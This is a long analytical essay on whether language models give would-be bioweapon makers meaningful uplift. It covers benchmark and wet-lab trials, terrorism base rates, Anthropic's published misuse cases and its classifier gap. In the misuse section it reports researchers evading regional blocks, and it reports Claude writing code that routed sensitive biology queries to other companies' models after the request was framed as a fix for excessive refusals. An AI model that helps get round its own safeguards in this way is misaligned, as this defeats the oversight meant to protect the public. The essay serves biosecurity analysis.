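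The main result is that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is also an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly three and a half times as high.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with models and 5.1 per cent without, while expert virologists scored 22.2 per cent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices scored 41.3 per cent with models and 10.4 per cent without, while experts scored 31.0 per cent. On a molecular biology exam, experts outscored novices with models, by 32.5 per cent to 25.3 per cent. Strict marking makes the ratios between novices' scores with and without models look especially large, because a novice who scores 5 per cent is doing little better than guessing, and even a modest score is a large multiple of that.

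Models alone often scored higher than novices using them. On the molecular biology exam, the best model scored 49.2 per cent by itself, nearly twice the score of novices who could consult it. On LAB-Bench, the general biology exam, models alone scored 60.5 per cent and novices with models scored 42.2 per cent. Most novices tried to check the models' answers, and about half were unsure what to believe when models gave conflicting answers. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

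The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many subjects. Novices with models scored 27.8 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on the exam early, so this result deserves less weight than the others.

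Models gave no measurable benefit on a long virology task, where people with only the internet scored 58.2 per cent and people with models scored 53.4 per cent. The researchers had given everyone the published paper the task was based on, and they think this turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If they are right, part of the models' value elsewhere came from finding the right source. But the evidence for this is weak, because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

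The study has other limits. Ten people are a small sample, however many questions they answer, and some participants had experience testing or prompting language models that an ordinary novice wouldn't have. Everyone also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Participants remained overconfident even with models. When they said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for people without models. Such overconfidence matters more in a laboratory than on an exam, because acting on a wrong answer can waste weeks.

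Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6 per cent of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards barely hinder misuse goes too far. The virology exam leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard should let many of its questions through. Only 11 per cent of participants used Claude Opus 4, the one model in the study that Anthropic had released with its stronger biological protections.

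### Active Site's laboratory trial

None of this work tested whether people could do the experiments. Anthropic had tested this in 2024 with eight people, some using Claude and the rest only the internet. It found no sign of uplift, but the procedures were basic and everyone did surprisingly well. It then helped sponsor a much larger trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

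*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. Many therefore knew some biology but almost nothing about laboratory work. They were fairly similar to the people with basic technical backgrounds described in Anthropic's threshold.

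The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models did not have the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content. Everyone had a four-hour lesson in using language models before learning which group they were in. They then worked alone in the laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.

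The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Together they stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to work out a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used a model.

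The researchers' main measure, registered in advance, was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). A one-sided test of whether the group with models did better gave a p-value of 0.759, which is high because that group did slightly worse.

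### What the low completion rate means

Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the model group to finish. At those rates, 75 people in each group would have given them a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Far fewer people finished than they or the specialists they consulted had expected, so the trial was much less able to detect an effect than planned. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the share who finished from 6.6 to about 12 per cent, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. If models had tripled the odds, raising the share to about 17 per cent, the chance would have been 73 per cent.

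Active Site's trial rules out a gain of 20 percentage points in the success rate, but not a doubling. The numbers who finished give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −10 to +7 points for the difference between the two groups' rates, and 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio. A fifth of the control group succeeded at Acme, the invented company, so a doubling there was the same as a gain of 20 points. When only about 6 per cent of people succeed without a model, a doubling is a gain of about 6 points.

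That might reassure a company worried about a few particular attackers, since most of them would fail with or without a model. It would be less reassuring to a company concerned with how many people could succeed in total, because doubling the success rate from 6 to 12 per cent would double that number. The result also shows that a few novices can complete all three core tasks in eight weeks without a model.

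The individual tasks showed some signs of a benefit. Growing cells went best, with success rates of 68.8 per cent with models and 55.3 per cent without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished early, the difference was larger and statistically significant, with rates of 79.7 and 62.5 per cent (p = 0.025). Both p-values are one-sided, and a two-sided test would roughly double them. The researchers also tested four tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests, so the result is promising but tentative.

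Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the statistical model's assumptions are right, there is a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies in that interval, and an 85.5 per cent probability that language models help at all. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it can't replace the main result.

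They also divided the tasks into 22 smaller steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models got that far. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the same people appear in every comparison and anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. The results still suggest that models helped people to start tasks and get further into them, even if they ran out of time or failed later. A real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, so this partial progress may matter more than the completion rate implies.

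The upper ends of the intervals are all below 2.8 times, the uplift Anthropic had treated as acceptable in its written trial. If Anthropic applied the same limit to laboratory work, the mid-2025 models would probably pass. But the laboratory trial covered only one part of making a weapon. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, and simplified some tasks. Before the results came out, Ho and Berg had warned that such choices could make uplift look larger than it is, while a short trial with less determined people could make it look smaller. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

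### The funders and advisers

Hong and colleagues name three funders: the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body; Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit; and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Open Philanthropy isn't among them. The forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on a ten-person advisory board, which commented on the design, considered the risks of publication and approved it. The funders had no authority over how the researchers designed or ran the trial.

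The two main funders had roughly opposite interests. Companies would benefit commercially from evidence that their models were harmless, while a non-profit concerned with pandemics could more easily make its case if the trial found a danger. To guard against bias, an independent statistician assigned participants to groups, and the researchers settled their methods before learning who had used models. After the trial ended, they lowered the standard for success on the virus task to match what their own staff could achieve with the materials provided. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new standard to favour either side.

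Many of the people who helped with the trial came from the same small field as those behind earlier studies. Staff at SecureBio, RAND and six AI companies advised on the design and operations. Anjali Gopal, who led the 2023 exercise with Llama 2, was among the advisers from Anthropic. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, who helped to develop the Virology Capabilities Test, sat on the committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions. This overlap could have affected which tasks the researchers chose, but it makes the null result more credible in one respect, because several of the advisers had published work suggesting that models were dangerous.

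### The SecureBio and RAND reanalysis

In November 2026 researchers at SecureBio and RAND published *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026). They went through participants' notebooks and conversations with models and concluded that the models had often given bad advice, which was another explanation for the null result. Many people had taken that result as evidence that novices lacked practical skill.

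They concentrated on the DNA task, which begins with decisions that people can make at a computer before any laboratory work. Of the 77 people with models, 60 got as far as requesting materials. The original analysis had counted 56 as making a correct request, but many had asked for several items, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, only 29 people's last attempts used an approach that could have worked, and 12 people succeeded.

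Counting the 12 successes out of 56 makes it seem that about four in five people failed because of their practical work. Counting them out of the 29 who started with a workable approach gives a success rate of 41 per cent, which is respectable for beginners. If all 60 had started with a workable approach and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12, so better advice could have roughly doubled the number who succeeded.

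That calculation assumes that the other 31 people were just as capable in the laboratory. But someone careful enough to choose the right approach is probably more careful at the bench too, so 41 per cent may be too high for the group as a whole. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who used the wrong approach might have failed even with the right one, and they describe 41 per cent as an upper figure.

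The counts also cover only people who had models. Explaining why the trial found no significant difference between the two groups requires knowing how often people with only the internet made the same mistakes. Hong and colleagues had found that the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, although they used the more generous count. So wrong advice can explain why many people with models failed, and it probably explains part of the null result. But the counts can't show how well those people would have done, compared with the internet group, if the advice had been right.

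Practical difficulty is still part of the explanation, since 17 of the 29 participants with a workable approach failed. The reanalysis covers only one of the three core tasks, and participants had to complete all three to succeed on the main measure.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written questions much better. They expect future trials to find more uplift, which is reasonable. But asking a newer model the old questions doesn't show whether a novice would ask for help at the right time, follow the answer and carry it out competently.

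Both institutions are Open Philanthropy grantees, and SecureBio has its own reason to prefer the explanation that bad advice caused the failures. It sells tests of what models know, and Active Site's trial had cast doubt on how much those tests reveal about novices in a laboratory. If the explanation is right, better test scores should eventually lead to better laboratory results, which would make the tests more useful. Some of the people who did the reanalysis had also advised on the trial or commented on the paper. Anyone with access to the notebooks the counts come from could check them, so the possible bias matters more for the interpretation and the forecast than for the counts.

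### Why computer and laboratory results differ

The table summarizes the three main trials. The percentages measure different things in each trial, so they are comparable within a row but not between rows.

| Trial | People | Measure | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 8 to 10 in each group | Average score for a written plan | 25% | 63% with Claude Opus 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 and 47 | Accuracy on computer tasks | About 5% | Just over 17% |
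| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completing three laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Improvement in the models can't explain these differences, because all three trials used models from around the middle of 2025, and Claude Opus 4 was available in each. Safeguards are also an unlikely explanation, since Anthropic removed them from its model and Active Site switched off the classifiers.

Some of the gap may be due to chance, since the laboratory trial's intervals are wide, but much of it probably comes from the difference in tasks. On a computer task, the model can produce the whole answer, and a person can score well by copying it. In Zhang and colleagues' study, models alone often beat the novices, which suggests that the novices sometimes made the models' answers worse. In a laboratory, a model of this kind cannot do the work for the novice, so its advice is useful only if the novice understands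 it and can carry it out.

Novices also have to write their own questions, whereas experts write the ones in exams. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Participants in their trial could get good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but the models often made errors on the DNA task, which required specific and accurate details. The group with models made its first requests for materials sooner but was no more likely to get them right.

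OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, describes a similar weakness in existing exams. Many use charts and images selected for scientific papers, which may not show the ambiguity of failed experiments and conflicting observations. OpenAI's new benchmark has 100 routine tasks that involve interpreting raw data. It may predict usefulness in a laboratory better than the older exams, but it tests an AI agent rather than a novice using one.

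Another possible explanation is that participants used the models poorly. In Active Site's trial, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph can show a problem that a beginner can't describe. But people who used models more or uploaded more images were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, as they should have been if poor use were the main problem. The researchers could test this only on that task, because too few people completed the others.

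Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants with models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without them became more convinced models would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to hold an instrument, which text conveys poorly.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

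Those results bear on a long-running argument about whether the need for tacit knowledge protects the public from novices. In *Tacit Knowledge*, Olvera argues that it does, because laboratory skills come from working alongside someone experienced, not from reading the whole internet. Delicate procedures depend on muscle memory and trained senses, which current methods of training AI don't capture. On this view, a novice with perfect instructions would still lack the skill to follow them or adapt them to a particular laboratory.

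The people on the other side mostly think this lumps together easy and difficult skills. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) draws on about 60 years of laboratory experience among SecureBio's scientists and ranks skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Learning to carry out a procedure in the right order or recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions or diagnose an undocumented failure can take years.

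Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but mainly argue that the simplest route to biological misuse doesn't require it. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students compete each year in iGEM, an international competition in which teams engineer biological systems.

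Those numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them have had teachers, colleagues and well-run laboratories. Olvera argues that they succeed because of this kind of help. Active Site's trial is better evidence because its participants had no human guidance. More than half of the people with only the internet grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. This result supports Jia and colleagues on basic skills, as does Anthropic's pilot, in which complete beginners did well at simple procedures.

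About 94 per cent of participants failed to finish the three core tasks, which gives the sceptics some support. But neither side can treat the low success rate as a measure of tacit knowledge, because the reanalysis shows that many participants with models failed to choose a workable approach. That is a lack of explicit knowledge, which a better model could supply without hands-on training.

Brent and McKelvey go further than Jia and colleagues, but their list of what a model can describe leaves out skills that nobody has put into words. Whether those skills matter depends on the project. Montague argues that a new pandemic pathogen would need repeated testing, which implies that developing one would take a great deal of expert judgement. Someone copying a known procedure would need less.

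Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the simplest dangerous project requires. Outsiders are unlikely to settle this, because a full public account of the project would help an attacker. Ho and Berg note that virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than other obstacles. One of those obstacles is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention, although many people already work in one. Participants in Active Site's trial started with a fully equipped laboratory, so the trial provides no evidence about how much this obstacle would slow a novice.

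### The need for newer trials

No published trial has used 2026 models to repeat Active Site's experiment. Rodriguez and colleagues still treated such a trial as future work in their reanalysis, published that November. The UK AI Security Institute has studied how people use models in laboratory work and says it hopes to release more of the results.

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, explained the delay in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Four people had worked on the project for more than a year. AI companies released four new leading models during the eight weeks of the trial alone. They often plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so they can't run a trial like this before each release.

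Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with Righetti's estimates of $0.4 million for developing the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark can be reused on later models, but its value falls quickly once models outscore the experts. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding another model costs relatively little once the participants have been recruited. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such work.

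Righetti proposes a large trial about every six months, to check whether the quicker tests companies run before each release predict anything about real laboratory work. If a trial revealed a danger, the company would tighten its safeguards on models already in use. He wants companies to develop those safeguards in advance, because they take months to build and refine. He also wants researchers to begin pilot studies of teams of experts, who are harder to recruit and whose success at new research is harder to define.

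His proposal depends on the company being able to change its decision. It can do so if people can use the model only through its own service, though the risk of misuse in the meantime must also be low. If anyone can download the model's weights, the company can't withdraw it, even if a trial finds substantial uplift six months after release.

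## Records of attacks and of misuse

Histories of terrorism give some idea of how many people want to cause a biological disaster and what happens to those who try, which trials with volunteers can't show. Terrorists have seldom used biological weapons and have killed very few people with them. Anthropic has now also described five cases of scientists using Claude for research that could support weapons development, but it doesn't claim that any of them meant harm.

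### Biological attacks over fifty years

In their RAND report on the planning experiment, Mouton and colleagues also counted past attacks. The Global Terrorism Database contains 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, and 36 of them involved a biological weapon. The report gives this share as 0.0001 per cent, but the correct figure is about 0.017 per cent, or one attack in 5,800. The mistake, which probably came from treating the fraction 0.00017 as a percentage, makes biological attacks look about 170 times rarer than they were.

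The 36 attacks killed nine people in total, an average of 0.25 per attack, and the median death toll was zero. The anthrax letters of 2001 probably account for five of the deaths. Mouton and colleagues say the toll is low partly because terrorists have to hide from the police and usually have limited means, which makes it hard to develop a biological weapon and deliver it on a large scale.

The count covers only terrorists, so it leaves out what governments have developed. It can also miss attacks that failed so completely that nobody noticed them. Some attacks by the best-known biological weapons programme outside a government failed in this way.

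### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, the wealthy Japanese cult that Sandbrink used as an example, ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet discovered, according to Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo’s biological weapons efforts*. In 1990 the cult set up a weapons laboratory, made large amounts of what it believed was a deadly toxin, and released it in several places, including near the Japanese parliament. The toxin was harmless and the attacks went unnoticed, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt.

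The cult had more success with chemical weapons. Zanders reports in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* that it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,500. Mouton and colleagues refer to a separate, failed attack on the same underground system with botulinum toxin.

Much of what outsiders know about Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011), whose research included interviews with leading members of the cult, some of them on death row. Presenting the study, Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

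Mouton and colleagues say instead that the cult failed because it did not understand the bacterium it was working with. A chatbot could have helped with that more easily than with practical skill. The cult probably lacked both understanding and skill, and we can't tell from one group's history which mattered more.

Bleek concludes that repeated failure didn't deter the cult. It kept trying for years, so an equally persistent group might benefit more from a model's troubleshooting than Active Site's eight-week trial suggests. But the cult also worked on chemical weapons, and it succeeded with those. Attackers who simply want to kill people may choose whatever weapon is easiest, so a model that made every kind somewhat easier to build wouldn't necessarily lead them to choose biological ones.

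Aum Shinrikyo strongly influences this debate because there are few other cases to study. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* calls it a key data point for that reason. Bleek counts the cult's programme and the 2001 anthrax letters as the only two known non-state efforts of their kind.

### What a low base rate can show

A base rate, or how often something has happened in the past, is a useful check on confident predictions. After Aum's attacks, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) looks back on those predictions after about 25 years. Terrorists had not carried out a biological attack on that scale, as 36 attacks had killed nine people in total.

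Experts are worried again. In a 2026 survey of more than 100 national security specialists, 70 per cent thought AI was meaningfully increasing the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*). The earlier mistake is a reason not to treat their agreement as strong evidence, though it doesn't make them wrong.

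The base rate is much less informative about a rare, very large event. If the chance of a catastrophic attack were 1 per cent a year, the chance of going 50 years without one would be about 61 per cent (0.99^50). If it were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be 95 per cent. Nobody could tell from 50 years without an attack which of these rates was right, even though one is ten times the other. The record does count against a rate of 6 per cent a year or more, because the chance of 50 years without a catastrophic attack would then be less than 5 per cent.

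Average death tolls have a similar weakness. If a 37th attack killed a million people, the average would rise from 0.25 deaths to about 27,000, while the median would still be zero. The median describes a typical biological attack well, but AI companies wrote their thresholds for exceptional ones.

The other difficulty is that almost all of these attacks took place before language models existed. The count could be low because few terrorists wanted to use biology, in which case better models should make little difference. But it could also be low because many would have used it and lacked the ability, and the old rate could then be a poor guide to the future.

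### Anthropic's five cases

On 10 September 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a report on misuse of its models that it had disrupted since December 2025. Most of it is about hacking, fraud, surveillance and similar activities, but one part describes five biological cases. As far as Anthropic knew, no company had published evidence of this kind before.

| Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
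|---|---|---|
| Making chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, spread more easily and evade immunity | Edited later research material | Blocked the original grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with data analysis and study design for weeks | Limited the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How the virus family that includes smallpox evades immunity | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
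| A catalogue of animal venoms, mainly for new medicines | Helped build the catalogue and a program for improving the molecules | Mostly did not block it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the computer work and with deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly did not block it |

Anthropic calls the people involved "working scientists" and withholds their names, institutions and countries, because identifying them could put them at risk. It banned the accounts it found. According to NBC News reporting quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic suspected the researchers in each case of having ties to a government or military in a country where the company doesn't offer Claude, of hiding their identity and location, or both.

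All five projects could have had peaceful purposes, such as vaccines or painkillers. Anthropic was more suspicious of the chikungunya project because the work was to take place at a military research institute. The company also cites Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive science. That history is a good reason not to treat an innocent-looking conversation as proof of an innocent project. But the five projects' scientists could then hardly clear themselves, since even a sincere account of their work would be consistent with a secret weapons programme.

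Anthropic estimates that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited, mainly clerical help. That seems to understate the help slightly, because it included designing studies and prioritizing experiments. Claude probably contributed most to the smallpox-family application, for which Claude Opus 5 supplied the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistical plan. A competent virologist could have written all this without a model, but it would have taken more than an hour. Nobody knows how the projects would have gone without Claude, so these cases can't be used to measure uplift.

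The chikungunya case also shows that a block may achieve little. The requests had come through a platform that served dozens of life scientists and hid their locations. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts, but the operator was back within days. The developers then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to other companies' models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, because the developers had described it as a fix for excessive refusals. The research continued, and Claude helped edit some of it. Anthropic still counts the case as one in which its classifiers worked, although they stopped only the original requests.

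### Scientists and novices

All five cases involved trained scientists, who had colleagues and in some cases high-containment laboratories. But most of the experiments on uplift concern novices, as do the thresholds that triggered stronger safeguards in 2025. Anthropic says its classifier let the venom and toxin work through by design, because it is meant to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe.

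The cases therefore do little to support the original reason for the safeguards. They are more relevant to the separate threshold for novel weapons, which concerns well-resourced teams. They also suggest that researchers should study experts more, as Righetti has proposed, because the people Anthropic has found doing worrying work with its models are experts.

Novices may still be trying. Anthropic chose its most notable cases for the report and says they "aren't typical misuse". It considers an openly stated wish to do harm a sign of an unsophisticated user, and expects its safeguards to stop most such requests. An unskilled would-be terrorist whom Claude refused at the first question might therefore not appear in the report.

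Other parts of the same report describe much clearer harm. One group of hackers, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and then test-fired the rocket, apparently without success. The biological cases have no known victims or weapon. Based only on what people have done with Claude so far, the case for treating cybersecurity as the leading danger is much stronger than the case for biology.

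### How outside experts read the cases

Two former officials read the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw the Pentagon's nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes under President Obama, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, according to Volz's New York Times story *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, thought the report gave real-world support to the fear that bad actors were secretly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

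Both went further than Anthropic did. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told the New York Times that the company didn't know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon. Anthropic concluded that the cases were evidence that researchers linked to worrying governments routinely got around its access controls, but not evidence of imminent biological threats to which Claude was contributing.

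Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more cautious in an interview for Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*. He said that studying the pathogens in the cases is not suspicious, because they already cause disease in parts of the world, and that the US military also pays for research on infectious diseases. He would want to know what the researchers had published, who funded them and whether their country had a weapons programme before judging whether the work belonged to one. He said that hiding from Anthropic might be a sign of secrecy, but ambitious scientists might also do it when they can't get the best tools legally. A second expert, whom Gounder doesn't name, also thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting around regional blocks.

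Koblentz's reading fits the published facts best. Weber may be right about some of the scientists, but Anthropic has released too little information for outsiders to confirm it.

Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, an Open Philanthropy grantee, was more concerned about the law than about the scientists' motives. He credited Anthropic with catching and disclosing the attempts, but pointed out that it had done both voluntarily. No US policy required companies to test their models for biological risks at the level of national security.

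### The August 2026 Risk Report

Four weeks earlier, on 14 August, Anthropic had published its own assessment of the catastrophic risks from its models. It rated the risk from both known and novel biological and chemical weapons as low, with "substantial uncertainty" about novel ones. Anthropic had recently changed its threshold for novel weapons.

According to Mowshowitz's commentary, Anthropic divided a catastrophe involving novel weapons into steps. It put the chance that any one threat actor would make a serious attempt at 1 to 10 per cent, the chance that an attempt would succeed at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that a weapon, once it existed, would be used deliberately or accidentally at 5 to 20 per cent a decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for a single actor. Mowshowitz reports overall estimates of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 a decade, which would fit about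 ten such actors.

These figures are judgements that are hard to test against history. Even at the top of the range, about 0.2 per cent a year, there would be a 90 per cent chance of no such event in 50 years. Mowshowitz thinks several of the numbers are too low. He argues that large states have often attempted such programmes when they thought they could succeed, and that pathogens can escape by accident. He also thinks a risk of 2 per cent a decade would deserve great effort.

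The Risk Report also disclosed a large gap in Anthropic's safeguards. From May 2025, when the company first released a model with its stronger biological protections, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on conversations between its models and the outside contractors it pays to give feedback on the models' answers. The Next Web reported that about 50,000 people had this access and produced some 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms couldn't have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of the firms.

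A setting meant for Anthropic's internal use stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and from recording what they would have flagged, so there was no list of suspicious conversations to review. Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read the messages sent during the months the setting was on, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and contractors hired to test the models with harmful requests produced 378. Anthropic found no evidence of worrying misuse in the remaining 62, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity writer's reading of the document.

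This is fairly reassuring about crude misuse. Anthropic reasons that a model would give an attacker meaningful help only over weeks of repeated use, which should leave many traces. But contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so they had plenty of opportunity for repeated use. Mowshowitz also doubts that an attacker would need weeks of help, since one stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer.

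The review was weakest at detecting careful attackers. Some contractors were hired to write harmful requests, so a reviewer who dismissed their transcripts as contract work could have missed a real attempt. The smallpox-family and toxin cases show that a disguised project can also look like ordinary science. Sonnet 5 was looking for harmful content and might not have recognised either kind of attempt.

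In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons as very low. In August it revised that rating to low because it had been wrong about how well its safeguards covered its models, not because the models themselves were more dangerous than it had thought. Its main remaining worry, a sensible one after an error that lasted 11 months, was that it might have other gaps it didn't know about. The size of the change in rating is hard to interpret because "low" and "very low" have no numerical definitions.

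### What company records leave out

A company can see only what people do with its own models. When the chikungunya platform sent questions to a competitor, Anthropic could not see the answers. People who download a model and run it on their own computers leave no record with its developer, so a determined attacker has good reason to choose a model that nobody monitors. Anthropic has also found that other developers can copy Claude's abilities, including ones useful for biology, by training their models on its answers, and that Claude's safeguards don't carry over.

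Anthropic detects misuse imperfectly even on its own service. A single request in a long project may look harmless, which is one reason the company wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. When it searched a month of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable potential for misuse. The search covered only institutions that Anthropic had identified, and many of the people it was looking for had tried to hide.

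The number of requests a classifier flags also depends on where the company sets the boundary. Anthropic retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier to flag far fewer harmless requests. If it flags fewer requests this year than last, the reason may be the new boundary rather than a change in what people ask.

Companies then decide what to publish. Anthropic used its five cases to argue for restricting advanced biology to trusted users and for keeping more data, both of which suit its existing plans. But ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It might therefore have preferred to say nothing about scientists evading its controls. These incentives conflict, so it is hard to say whether the published cases make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. Other companies' silence is not evidence that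 their users behave better.

A lack of attacks would not prove that the models are safe. Mowshowitz expects no attack until well after models have made one possible for some of the people who want to carry it out, because those people are so few and face so many obstacles. If he is right, records of attacks will be among the last evidence of the danger to appear.

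## Forecasts, expected harm and the costs of the priority

If a biological attack would be among the last signs of danger, AI companies can't wait for one before deciding how much protection they need. They have to weigh harm that may never happen against the burden of preventing it. The main published estimates suggest that models with certain abilities could add an average of between about a thousand and tens of thousands of deaths a year. That is enough to justify preparing safeguards. But the figures depend heavily on guesses about how many people want to cause an epidemic, and they don't show that biology deserves more attention than every other danger.

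### The argument for acting early

Contagion is the main reason to worry about biology before anyone has shown that models help attackers. An epidemic, unlike a bombing, can keep growing after the attacker has stopped. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives the example of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people. Raising its yearly probability by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year (300,000 × 0.005). Attacks that don't spread would need to happen more than ten times a year, killing over 100 people each time, to cause 1,000 deaths. Past biological attacks by terrorists have fallen far short of that.

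The second part of the argument is about timing. Laboratory trials and safeguards both take a long time to prepare, so a company that waited for a positive trial would have evidence about a model it had already replaced and might have no classifier ready for the new one.

The third part concerns irreversible mistakes. A developer can't recall copies of a model once it has published the weights, which is a strong reason for caution about open release. The reason is weaker for a company that runs its model on its own computers, because it can add safeguards later, although it can't undo the help it has already given.

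The same argument applies to cyberattacks and loss of control, which could also do great harm and take time to protect against. It also requires some estimate of probability, because otherwise any imaginable catastrophe would justify any safeguard. The greater a safeguard's drawbacks, the more probable the harm must be, so companies need better evidence to block biologists' questions than they needed to write a threshold.

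### The survey of experts

The best-known estimate comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent.

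The researchers then described 13 results that AI models might achieve in tests in early 2026, and asked for a new forecast assuming each one. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the experts' median rose to 1.5 per cent if a model matched a top team of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test. Some other abilities had a similar effect, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

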